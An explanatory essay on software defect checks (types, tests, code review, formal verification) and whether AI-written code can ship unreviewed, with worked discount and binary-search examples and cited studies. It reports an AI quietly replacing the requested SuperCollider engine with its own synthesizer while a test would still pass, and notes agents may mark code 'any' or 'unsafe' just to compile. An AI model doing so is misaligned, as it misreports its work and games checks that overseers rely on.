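# Types, proofs and code review as ways to reduce software errors, and whether AI-written code can be accepted without human review

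## What a software check does, and how several checks combine

Programmers use software checks to look for defects before a program reaches its users. A defect is a fault that makes a program behave differently than intended under some condition. A compiler can reject some faulty programs. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. Tests run the program on chosen inputs, and in code review a second person reads each change before the team accepts it. Most teams combine several of these checks because each one misses defects that another may catch.

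AI systems now write code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company that told its developers to double their output, the share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. Some teams have dropped human review altogether. At McCarthy's company, StrongDM, the rule is "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Whether that is reckless depends on which errors each remaining check can catch, and on how much these overlap with the errors a human reviewer would find.

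### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop wants to reward large orders, and someone writes: "Orders of €100 or more get 10% off." That sentence is a specification, a statement of what a program must do, precise enough to check the program against. A programmer may turn it into code, or a coding agent may: an AI system that edits files, runs programs and submits changes with little human direction. GitHub, a company that hosts shared code, offers one that it says can "independently write, run, and test code". Say the result is this line:

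`if total > 100 then total = total * 0.9`

The line has a defect. The symbol `>` means "more than", but the request was for "or more", so a customer whose basket comes to exactly €100 pays full price.

In many languages, a compiler has to translate code before the code can run. If the language has a static type system, the compiler also applies rules at this stage to reject certain faulty programs. If the author had compared the basket's total with the customer's name, the compiler would have rejected the code because one is a number and the other is text. It accepts `>` because comparing two numbers is valid.

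A test is a short program that runs the new code on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests that expect a €150 basket to cost €135 and a €50 basket to cost €50 both pass. Only a test at exactly €100 exposes the defect, and an author who had that case in mind would probably have written the line correctly. A fuzzing tool runs the code on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes or broken rules. It may well try €100, but the code doesn't crash when a customer overpays by €10, so the tool reports no problem unless someone has given it a rule for the right price.

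The author then opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes for others to check before the team merges it into the project's shared code. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a reviewer sees the changed lines, the results of automated tests and builds, any alerts from code-scanning tools, and anything still blocking the merge, such as a missing approval. A reviewer who compares the line of code with what was requested has a decent chance of spotting the wrong symbol. After the merge, the team releases the change to customers. Some teams release to a few users first, so that a defect the earlier checks missed does limited harm before someone withdraws the change.

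### Two ways of checking and two questions to ask

Types, proofs and human reading examine the text of a program, while tests and fuzzing run it. Lecture notes from the University of California, Irvine, *Lifecycle Verification & Validation*, make the same distinction between "nonexecution-based" and "execution-based" testing. A run shows what the program did with its database and operating system, but only on one input. A type rule or a proof can cover every possible input, but only for properties that someone has stated, and only if the machine behaves as the text assumes. A human reader can in principle notice anything, including that the change is a bad idea, but reading provides no guarantees.

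A second distinction matters more to the argument about unread code. Verification checks whether the code meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is what people want. In their training slides, Quality Improvement Consultants credit the usual short form of these questions to a 1984 article by the software engineer B. W. Boehm: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

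Once `>` is corrected to `>=` in the shop example, the code does exactly what the request asked. A customer can then buy a €100 gift card for €90, spend it on another gift card, and so on. The shop never wanted that, yet a compiler will accept the code, tests derived from the request will pass, and a proof against the request would succeed, because the code matches the request. Someone who knows the business has to notice the problem. They could do so by reading the pull request, or by reading the one-sentence request without looking at any code.

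LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) describes a real case of the same gap. Sam Aaron, who develops music software, asked an AI system to make an existing sound engine, SuperCollider, run in a web browser. Half an hour later he had a demo that made sound, but the AI had quietly substituted its own synthesizer for SuperCollider. A test for whether the demo made sound would still have passed.

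AI reviewers have the same problem when they have no specification. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several small functions and asked Anthropic's model Claude to review them. Claude found textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. In all five runs it missed an incorrect method of interpolating interest rates. That code was tidy and was wrong only because it broke a bond-market convention. Zietsman used very few bugs and chose them to test his own hypothesis, so the detection rates mean little. Still, it is plausible that Claude missed the interest-rate bug because, without the convention, it had nothing to compare the code with.

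### How many defects get through

If a program starts with N defects, and the first check catches a fraction e₁ of them, the second a fraction e₂ of whatever reaches it, and so on, then the number left is

N × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, in *Prioritization of Software Process Improvements*, give a version of this formula from COQUALMO, a model that predicts how many defects a project will ship. The model includes three checks (automated analysis, peer review and testing), and its catch rates come from a panel of experts. A related measure is the share of all defects that a team removes before delivery. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, put the American average at about 85% and argued that testing alone cannot reach the levels of the best projects.

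To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a body of code contains 1,000 defects, and types catch 15% of them, tests 50% and human review 60% (close to the 60–65% that LeadDev cites from Jones for formal inspections). With all three checks, 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 170 defects remain. Without review, 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 425 remain, so a team that stops reviewing code ships two and a half times as many. Any replacement for human review has to be judged by how many of the 425 defects missed by types and tests it catches. A tool that finds 60% of all defects is a poor substitute if the tests would have found most of those anyway.

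### When checks miss the same defects

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so that review catches 60% of the defects that tests missed, just as it would catch 60% of all defects. This assumption is rarely safe, because a defect that tests miss often appears only in an unusual situation, which a reviewer may well overlook too.

In another invented example, the average catch rates are the same, but 60% of the defects are easy to catch and 40% are hard. Types still catch 15% of each kind. Tests catch 80% of the easy defects and 5% of the hard ones, which averages to 50%. Review catches 90% of the easy defects and 15% of the hard ones, which averages to 60%.

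| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects at the start | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Left after types | 510 | 340 | 850 |
| Left after tests | 102 | 323 | 425 |
| Left after review | 10 | 275 | 285 |

About 285 defects remain instead of 170. Review removes 140 instead of 255, because three quarters of the defects that reach the reviewer are now hard. Accepting code unread therefore adds fewer defects than the simple formula suggests. But adding more checks with the same blind spot also removes fewer. A second reviewer just like the first would remove about 50 of the 285, while the formula gives 171.

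*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives the general rule. Each check has some probability of missing each possible fault. The chance that two checks both miss a randomly chosen fault is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of the two sets of probabilities. The covariance measures how far the faults that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. In the example above, tests miss 50% on average, review misses 40%, and the covariance is 0.135. The chance that both miss a defect is therefore 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.335, so they both miss 285 of the 850 defects that survive the type checker.

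When a team repeats one check, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative, so repetition does worse than the independence formula predicts unless every fault is equally hard to find. The covariance can be negative if the two checks are of different kinds, and the pair then does better than the formula predicts.

Littlewood and colleagues found a modest example of the second effect in data from an experiment on railway signalling programs. Computer science students learned either to check code without running it or to test it, then looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another by 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers. On average, checkers missed 42.6% of the faults and testers 48.3%, so if their misses were independent, a checker and a tester together would miss 20.6%.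 Calculating fault by fault gives 18.9%, compared with 24.4% for two checkers and 30.6% for two testers. The improvement over independence is small, and on one of the two programs the mixed pair did slightly worse than independence would predict. These pair figures are also calculated, since no checker and tester actually worked together. Still, on both programs the mixed pair would have missed fewer faults than two checkers or two testers.

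Separate authors do not guarantee independent failures either. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested this in the 1980s. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification without talking to one another, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures were traced to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131.

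A check can also lose its independence if it is based on the thing it checks. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions that five AI models had written to programming exercises, and had the models write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults. Tests that it wrote from the task description alone caught 25%. Showing a model both the description and the code worked hardly better than showing it the code alone. The 14% and 25% rates are low partly because the researchers left out the easiest faults, so the difference between them is more useful than either rate. In the shop example, an agent would make the same mistake if it wrote `>` and then wrote a test expecting a €100 basket to cost €100.

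The same thing happens in organisations with many checks. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed the Windows computers that received it. One file defined 21 input fields for a feature, but the code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch went undetected. The build tools did not compare the two numbers, and a separate validator assumed that all 21 values would be supplied. The automated tests and the first live updates used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update required a real comparison in that field, and the program read past the end of its data. Because the tests and earlier updates had all left the same field unexercised, each success gave little new evidence that the code worked. CrowdStrike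 has since added a compile-time check on the number of inputs, tests that use every field, and staged release.

### Ten times the code

COQUALMO, as Beckhaus and colleagues describe it, multiplies the defects that programmers introduce by the size of the software. If a team writes ten times as much code, with as many defects per line and the same checks, ten times as many defects get through. That is 1,700 in the first invented example and about 2,850 in the second. Each feature is no worse than before, but people have ten times as many failures to deal with. To stay at 170 in the first example, the team would have to cut the share of defects that escape every check from 17% to 1.7%. If it gives up review because nobody can read that much code, 4,250 get through.

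Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming manual *Clean Code*, said in July 2026 that he read none of the code his agents produced and relied instead on "extreme constraints", meaning many kinds of tests and quality measures. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes him, notes that he has since backed away from part of that approach, and adds that reading code was never foolproof. It therefore seems right to compare automated checks with real reviewers, who are often tired and miss things. But a real reviewer may also question the request itself, and after the review at least one person besides the author understands the change and can answer for it. Which checks, if any, can replace that reviewer?

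## Type safety: which errors a compiler can rule out

When nobody reads the code, type checking is the easiest check a team can still run. The type checker examines every line each time someone compiles the program, however much code is added. But it rules out only a narrow range of errors, and that range depends on the language.

### Progress and preservation

A type is a label for a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text, that determines which operations make sense on it. Suppose a program has to work out `"Maria" * 0.9`, and the language only has a rule for multiplying numbers. The program hasn't finished, but no rule covers its next step, so programming-language researchers call it "stuck". Type safety is the guarantee that a program accepted by the type checker never gets stuck. Researchers usually prove this for a language in two parts:

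- **Progress:** a well-typed program has either finished or can take another step.
- **Preservation:** when a well-typed program takes a step, the result is still well typed and has the same type.

In symbols, ⊢ e : τ means that the type checker gives the expression e the type τ, and e → e′ means that e becomes e′ in one step of running. A value is a finished result, such as the number 135. Then:

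- **Progress:** if ⊢ e : τ, then e is a value or there is some e′ such that e → e′.
- **Preservation:** if ⊢ e : τ and e → e′, then ⊢ e′ : τ.

The online shop's discount for a €150 basket is `if 150 > 100 then 150 * 0.9 else 150`. The type checker gives the whole expression the type number because the condition is either true or false and both branches are numbers. The first step turns it into `if true then 150 * 0.9 else 150`, the second into `150 * 0.9`, and the third into 135. Progress guarantees that an unfinished well-typed expression can take a next step, and preservation guarantees that the result is still well typed, so progress applies again after every step, however long the run.

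A type-safe program may still run forever. It may also crash, because most languages define some failures, such as dividing by zero, as an orderly stop with an error message. That stop counts as a permitted step, so the program isn't stuck. A language's designers decide which errors its types rule out and which can still occur when the program runs.

Type checkers also reject some harmless programs. The expression `if true then 5 else "five"` always produces 5, but many checkers reject it because the branches have different types. No checker can accept every harmless program and reject all the others, because it would have to predict what any program will do. Programmers therefore want ways around the rules, and most languages offer some.

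### Soundness and deliberate gaps

A type system is sound if every program it accepts is free of the errors it is designed to exclude. Microsoft's TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, is deliberately unsound so that typed code can mix freely with the large amount of untyped JavaScript.

The best-known gap is a type called `any`, which switches checking off for a value. Bogner and Merkel (2022), in *To Type or Not to Type*, describe its common use: a team moving an old JavaScript project to TypeScript marks values as `any` and replaces the labels gradually. But `any` also gets into new code. Suppose the shop receives an order as a message from another system:

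`const order: Order = JSON.parse(message)`

`JSON.parse` turns the message into data of type `any`, so the compiler lets the programmer treat it as an `Order` with a numeric total without checking that it is one. If the other system sent the total as the text "100", adding a €5 delivery charge produces "1005", because JavaScript joins the number to the text instead of adding it. The compiler removes the types before the program runs, so the running program doesn't check the message against them. To catch such errors, the programmer has to write code that checks the message when it arrives.

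### Three errors, two of which a compiler can catch

**Mixing up two numbers.** The shop numbers its customers and its orders, and stores both as whole numbers. If the function that cancels an order accepts any whole number, a programmer can pass it customer number 7041 by mistake and cancel a stranger's order 7041. Rust, a language for low-level software, lets the programmer declare two separate types:

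```
struct CustomerId(u64);
struct OrderId(u64);

fn cancel_order(id: OrderId) { ... }

cancel_order(customer.id);   // error: expected OrderId, found CustomerId
```

Both types hold an ordinary number when the program runs, so the distinction doesn't slow the program down. Someone could still wrap a customer number as an `OrderId` where the program first reads it, but only those few lines need checking, instead of every call. In TypeScript, `type OrderId = number` offers no such protection because it only gives `number` a second name.

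**Using freed memory.** Programs ask for memory, use it, and free it so that other parts can reuse it. In C, the programmer decides when to free it. If another part of the program then uses the old address, it will read or overwrite whatever is there now, and an attacker who controls what is there may be able to take over the program.

Rust prevents this through ownership. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Code can hand ownership to another function, after which the old name no longer works. It can also lend out a reference, but the compiler rejects the program if anything might use that reference after the memory is gone. Here is a small example:

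```
let basket = vec![40, 60];    // a list of two prices
let first = &basket[0];       // a reference to the first price
drop(basket);                 // free the list
println!("{}", first);        // print the first price
```

The compiler reports an error at the third line because the fourth line still uses the list. Without the fourth line, the program compiles. Rust catches some memory errors only when the program runs. If code calculates a position in a list of ten prices and tries to read an eleventh, Rust checks the position and stops the program. The customer sees a crash, but the program never reads memory that belongs to something else.

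**Adding a discount.** This function also compiles:

```
fn apply_discount(total: Money, discount: Money) -> Money {
    total + discount
}
```

If a function adds a discount instead of subtracting it, a customer with a €150 basket and a €15 discount pays €165 instead of €135. Adding two amounts of money gives another amount of money, so progress and preservation both hold. The declared type requires only that the function take two amounts and return one, so a function that always returned zero would also satisfy it.

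A programmer could make `Discount` a separate type and define only subtraction for it, so that code adding a discount no longer compiled. These types would still not specify whether a €100 basket qualifies for the discount. Some languages have types precise enough to express that rule, but checking them amounts to proving that the program meets a specification.

### How many defects types would prevent

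To measure how many bugs a type checker could catch, Gao, Bird and Barr (*To Type or Not to Type*, 2017) sampled 400 bugs that developers had fixed in JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added type annotations to the part that the fix changed, and ran two checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each checker reported an error on 60 of the bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval: 11.5% to 18.5%), and together they caught 63. Of the bugs that both missed, 78% were failures to implement the specification correctly, such as adding a discount to a price instead of subtracting it.

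All of these bugs had already reached their projects' shared code. The 15% leaves out mistakes that a type checker would have flagged while the programmer was still writing the code, so Gao and colleagues think it greatly understates the value of types. But it is close to the right number for a team deciding which checks to keep, because it estimates what types add to the checking those projects already did. The researchers also knew where each bug was when they added the type annotations, which biases the figure upward. They reply that a project committed to types would already have had most of those annotations.

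The result also depends on how strict the checker is. TypeScript caught 60 bugs, but 22 of them only because version 2.0 had added an option that rejects code which uses a possibly missing value as though it were always there. The previous version would have caught 38, or just under 10% of the bugs studied.

An effect of this size is hard to detect by comparing whole projects. In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) compared 729 projects in 17 languages. They counted a commit (a recorded change) as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "error" or "fix". They estimated how the number of fixes varied with language, allowing for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of commits. For every four bug fixes in a project in an average language, the model predicted about five in a comparable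 C++ project and three in one written in Haskell, which has strict static types. Ray and colleagues called the effects small and warned that the differences might reflect the kind of people who choose each language.

The study's best result, about 35% fewer bug fixes than average for TypeScript, was largely a mistake. The study listed Bitcoin's software, which is written mainly in C++, as a leading TypeScript project because files that translate a program's menus into other languages can also have names ending in ".ts". *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2019) found that only 16 of the 41 projects labelled TypeScript contained any. Professional developers also checked a sample of 400 commits for the paper and found that 36% of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes, including one that was counted because "infix" contains "fix".

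After Berger and colleagues corrected for these and other problems, only four of the original eleven associations between language and bug fixes remained, all very small. C++ had more fixes than average, while Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer. C++ has static types, and Clojure and Ruby do not, so the remaining results give little support to static typing. Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, objected that they had corrected the TypeScript error in a 2017 version and that the reanalysis mostly confirmed their findings. But they agreed that there may be no effect.

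Bogner and Merkel compared 299 JavaScript applications with 305 in TypeScript and found that bug fixes made up 20.6% of commits in the TypeScript projects and 12.6% in the JavaScript ones. I doubt that TypeScript causes bugs, though this is a guess. Teams that track their bugs carefully also record more fixes, and they may be more likely to choose TypeScript.

 The measure counts recorded repairs, so it cannot separate buggy software from well-kept records.

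Experiments avoid that problem by giving people the same tasks. In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) compared Java with Groovy, which they treated as Java without type annotations. They measured how long programmers took to get their code to pass all the supplied tests. Types saved time when people had to use undocumented classes (ready-made pieces of code) or fix type errors, but made no significant difference when they had to fix errors in what the program did.

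Other experiments gave mixed results. Hanenberg and colleagues describe an earlier one in which 49 people spent an average of 27 hours writing two parts of a language processor. Those without static types finished the first part faster, and the two groups passed similar numbers of tests on the second. In another, by Prechelt and Tichy, 34 people wrote C programs with and without a compiler that checked function arguments. According to The Shape of Code (2014), work took about 10% longer without the checks, and differences between programmers were about five times as large as that effect.

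Most of these experiments measured time, so they provide little evidence about how many defects reach users. The clearest benefit was that types help people find their way around unfamiliar code, which matters less to a team whose members never read the code. Types may help a coding agent that reads the code before changing it, but these experiments tested only people.

### Memory safety in Android

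The evidence on memory safety is much stronger. Google has been writing more of Android's new low-level code in Rust instead of C or C++. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities, meaning memory errors that an attacker could exploit, fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 within about five years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. The usual industry figure is 70%.

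Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code over the years. A rate based on one finding is very uncertain, and attackers have had longer to search the older code. Even if the true Rust rate were five times as high, though, it would be about a thousandth of the rate for C and C++.

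Google's other comparisons cover all kinds of defects. The team rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review. Google compared changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages, but it did not assign the work at random. Rust changes may more often belong to new, self-contained components, while C++ changes may involve older code that is harder to alter safely, which could explain part of the fourfold difference in rollbacks.

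A thousandfold difference in vulnerabilities is much harder to explain away. No plausible gap in skill or in the age of the code is that large, and the mechanism is clear, because Rust's compiler rejects the errors that Google is counting. The GitHub studies counted fixes for every kind of bug, most of which no type system could have prevented. Ray and colleagues classed only about 5% of bug fixes as memory errors, so a language that eliminated all memory errors would reduce total fixes by about 5%, which would be easy to miss when a third of the labels are wrong.

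Only teams that would otherwise use a language like C or C++ get this benefit. Java, Python and JavaScript already prevent ordinary code from using freed memory, by keeping each piece of memory until nothing refers to it. An online shop written in TypeScript would gain little memory safety by moving to Rust.

### What unsafe blocks do to the guarantee

An operating system has to control hardware and call existing C code, and Rust's compiler cannot verify that either is safe. Rust therefore lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`. Code in the block can do a few things the compiler otherwise forbids, such as using a raw pointer to read memory or calling a C function. The compiler still enforces its other rules there, including the ownership rules for ordinary references.

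The compiler then guarantees memory safety only if the code in every unsafe block is correct. A mistake in one block can corrupt memory that ordinary code uses later, so the crash may appear far from its cause. Programmers try to contain the risk by putting each unsafe block inside a small function that checks its inputs, so the rest of the program can call the function without special care.

About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and the one potential vulnerability came from unsafe code. It was in CrabbyAVIF, an image-handling component, and allowed the program to write past the end of a piece of memory. Android's memory allocator had surrounded that memory with guard pages, areas that no program may touch, so the faulty write caused a crash instead of silent corruption. The crash made the error impossible to exploit and helped Google find it.

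Unsafe Rust nevertheless seems to be much safer than C. At the historical C and C++ rate, 200,000 lines of unsafe Rust (4% of 5 million) would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons, including the additional scrutiny that unsafe blocks get. A team that merges code unread loses that scrutiny unless it still reviews unsafe blocks. Reviewing them would take fairly little work, since a simple search finds every block, though reviewers would also have to read the surrounding code that each block relies on. A team can also set the compiler to reject unsafe blocks in its own code, but the outside libraries it uses may still contain them.

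### Types and AI-written code

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model picks one. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler et al., 2025) adds a filter before the pick that removes any token after which the program could no longer be completed in a way that passes the type checker.

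The filter is difficult to build because it has to check unfinished code. Suppose the model has written `let label: string = order.id`, where `order.id` is a number and the label has to be text. The code is wrong as it stands, but the model could still continue with `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. The filter should therefore allow a full stop next and block a semicolon, which would end the statement. Mündler and colleagues do this with what they call prefix automata, which track the ways the code so far can still be completed. They built the method for a small, simplified language, then extended it to TypeScript.

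The filter cut compilation errors by more than half across a varied set of models, on tasks that involved writing, translating and repairing code. The share of programs that worked correctly also rose. This matters more, because a team's compiler would have stopped the compilation errors from reaching users anyway. But the filter has the same limits as the type checker it uses, so it would miss the wrong symbol in the shop's discount rule, as the compiler did.

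The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies selling access to a model often do not provide in full. A coding agent can get similar information after writing code by running the compiler, reading the errors and trying again. Sumner relied on this process when he used Claude to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors his team kept fixing (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). This was a single project with no parallel version for comparison. A better test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without type checking, as Hanenberg and colleagues did with people.

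Even without such a test, there is a reasonable case for having agents use stricter languages. Static types have traditionally required people to spend time writing annotations and fixing compiler errors, and an agent takes over most of that work. The risk is that an agent told to make the code compile will label a troublesome value `any` or put the code in an unsafe block. Bogner and Merkel counted uses of `any` with ESLint, an automatic code checker, and a team can set the same tool to block merges that add new ones.

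## Formal verification: what a proof guarantees and what it assumes

The type checker missed the errors in the online shop's discount code because the types did not state the discount rule. With formal verification, someone writes the rule down and a machine checks a proof that the code follows it for every input. The rule could be that totals of €100 or more get a 10% discount and smaller totals stay the same. The version with `>` breaks this rule when the total is exactly €100, so it cannot be proved correct, and many tools would report that total as a counterexample.

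But a proof is about a mathematical model of a program, and the program itself runs on a real machine.

### Proving a binary search correct

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. This version searches a list `a` of n entries, at positions 0 to n − 1:

```
low = 0
high = n
while low < high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2           // rounded down
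    if a[mid] == key:  return mid
    if a[mid] < key:   low = mid + 1
    else:              high = mid
return -1                            // key is not in the list
```

Suppose the shop looks for order number 40 in the list 12, 19, 23, 31, 40, 58, 77. The program compares 40 with 31 and discards the first four entries, then compares it with 58 and discards the last two. That leaves 40, at position 4 counting from zero. *Loop invariants* (2012) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that many programmers got the details of this method wrong "the first few times they tried".

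The specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition, which must be true before the program starts, is that the list is in ascending order. The postcondition must be true when the program finishes. If the result is a position, the entry there equals the key, and if the result is −1, the key is nowhere in the list. The proof covers only sorted lists, so whoever uses the function must make sure the list is sorted.

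Loops are the hard part, because a loop may run any number of times. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after every pass. *Binary Search Variants* (2026) gives this one:

- 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n.
- Every entry to the left of position `low` is smaller than the key.
- Every entry at position `high` or to the right of it is larger than the key.

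Before the first pass, `low` is 0 and `high` is n. No entries lie before index 0 or from index n onward, so the invariant holds.

During a pass, `low` is less than `high`, so their average rounded down, `mid`, satisfies `low ≤ mid < high`. If the middle entry equals the key, the program returns its position, which satisfies the postcondition. If the middle entry is too small, so is everything to its left, because the list is sorted. The program can then move `low` to `mid + 1`, which is no greater than `high`. If the middle entry is too large, so is everything to its right, and the program can move `high` to `mid`. The invariant holds after either move.

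Every pass that doesn't return a result shrinks the gap between `low` and `high`, so the loop must end. *DAReing to reduce the annotation overheads of verified programs* (2017) uses the same quantity, `high − low`, in a machine-checked version of the proof. When the loop ends, `low` equals `high`, so every entry before `low` is too small and every entry from `high` onward is too large. The key is therefore not in the list, and −1 is the right answer.

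Someone who relies on this proof has to read the precondition and the postcondition, but not the invariant. *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014) points out that a different search method would have the same postcondition but probably need quite different invariants. The programmer finds out about a wrong invariant because the proof fails, but the proof may well succeed with a wrong postcondition.

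### The midpoint bug

One step in the proof assumes that `(low + high) / 2` lies between `low` and `high`, which is true of ideal integers but can be false on most computers. A Java `int` has 32 bits, and a sum above its maximum of 2,147,483,647 wraps around to a negative number. If `low` is 1,500,000,000 and `high` is 2,000,000,000, the program computes their sum as −794,967,296 and sets `mid` to −397,483,648. The list has no such position, so Java stops the program with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

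Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described this bug in a binary search he had written for Java's standard library. It had been there for about nine years when it broke someone's program. The same bug went unnoticed for two decades in Jon Bentley's well-known book *Programming Pearls*, even though Bentley had proved his binary search correct and then tested it. The bug appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, a size Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s, so Bentley's tests missed it, as his proof had.

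One repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces a number larger than `high`. Bloch concluded that even proved programs need testing. His suggested repair for C relied on an addition whose result the C standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008.

Bentley wrote his proof for people to read, but checking it by machine would not necessarily have exposed the bug. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has integers of unlimited size. It can correctly accept the original midpoint calculation because the compiled program uses unlimited integers too. If a programmer copied the proved code into Java by hand, the bug would come back. Verus, a verifier for Rust, works on code whose integers have a fixed size, and it rejects `low + high` until the programmer proves that the sum fits. *AutoVerus* (2024) explains that Verus also provides unlimited integers because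 fixed-size ones are hard for its solver to handle. A proof about either kind of integer holds only for programs that use that kind.

### Three kinds of verifier

**Bounded model checkers** need the least help from the programmer. As *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) describes the method, the tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. It then translates every path through the program into a logical formula that is true only if the program breaks a stated rule. A solver searches for values that make the formula true, and any values it finds give an input on which the program fails. If there are none, the program obeys the rule up to that number of passes through each loop. This is a proof only if the loops can never run longer. Otherwise the tool reports "unknown".

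In *CBMC*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) demonstrate one such tool on a C function that removes the minus sign from a number. The first run reported success, but only because the tool had no rule to check. After they turned on the overflow check, the tool found that the function fails on −2,147,483,648, because the positive version is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer.

Kroening and colleagues also check a binary search on a list of 16 entries. Six copies of the loop are enough, since each pass at least halves the range, and the tool proves that the program never reads outside the list. The tool doesn't check whether the search finds anything. Their code moves left when the middle entry is too small, so it works only on lists sorted from largest to smallest, but the tool would report success for either order. With 16 entries, `low + high` never exceeds 31, so this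 check would not have exposed the midpoint bug.

**Automated verifiers** such as Dafny and Verus can handle lists of any length, but the programmer has to write the precondition, postcondition and invariants next to the code. The tool turns each step of the proof into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether formulas about objects such as numbers and lists can be true. One step for binary search is to show that if the invariant holds while `low` is less than `high` and the middle entry is too small, then it still holds after `low` becomes `mid + 1`. The solver looks for a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the step is proved.

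Verus can then delete the annotations and leave ordinary Rust code. According to *Verus* (2023), its proofs also build on Rust's ownership rules, which helps when code manipulates memory directly. Automated verifiers are most frustrating when a proof fails. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the error message often doesn't show whether the fault is in the code, the specification or the approach to the proof.

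**Proof assistants** such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are for proofs that a solver cannot find by itself. A person, or increasingly an AI system, builds the proof using tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that because of this check, nobody has to trust the tactics, however complicated they are. Proof assistants can handle much deeper properties than the other tools, but they have traditionally required years of expert work.

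### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it says. For a typical verified program, it includes:

- the specification and every definition it uses
- the model of the programming language and the processor, including the size of an integer
- the proof checker, and the scripts that run it and report the result
- the compiler and the runtime (supporting code that every program in the language uses), unless the proof extends to the machine code
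- unproved code that passes data to the proved part or acts on its results
- the operating system and the hardware

The specification is on the list because proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean" (Trustworthy Systems, *The Proof*).

Even a small kernel can have bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe two. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July and fixed the second, found by Ramana Kumar, six days later. An attacker could exploit the second bug even when the user checked the proof with comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator can run several independently written kernels, and at least one of them did not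 have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit this bug in Lean's kernel and a different bug in that other kernel.

Someone had to construct these proofs deliberately, so the bugs are a small worry for a team that is honestly trying to prove its claims. But Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs separate from one another. Researchers finished proving it correct in Isabelle in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years and some 200,000 lines, for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works this out as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. The real ratio is slightly higher because, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof left out 1,200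 lines of start-up code. That makes about 27 lines of proof for each of the 7,500 lines it covered.

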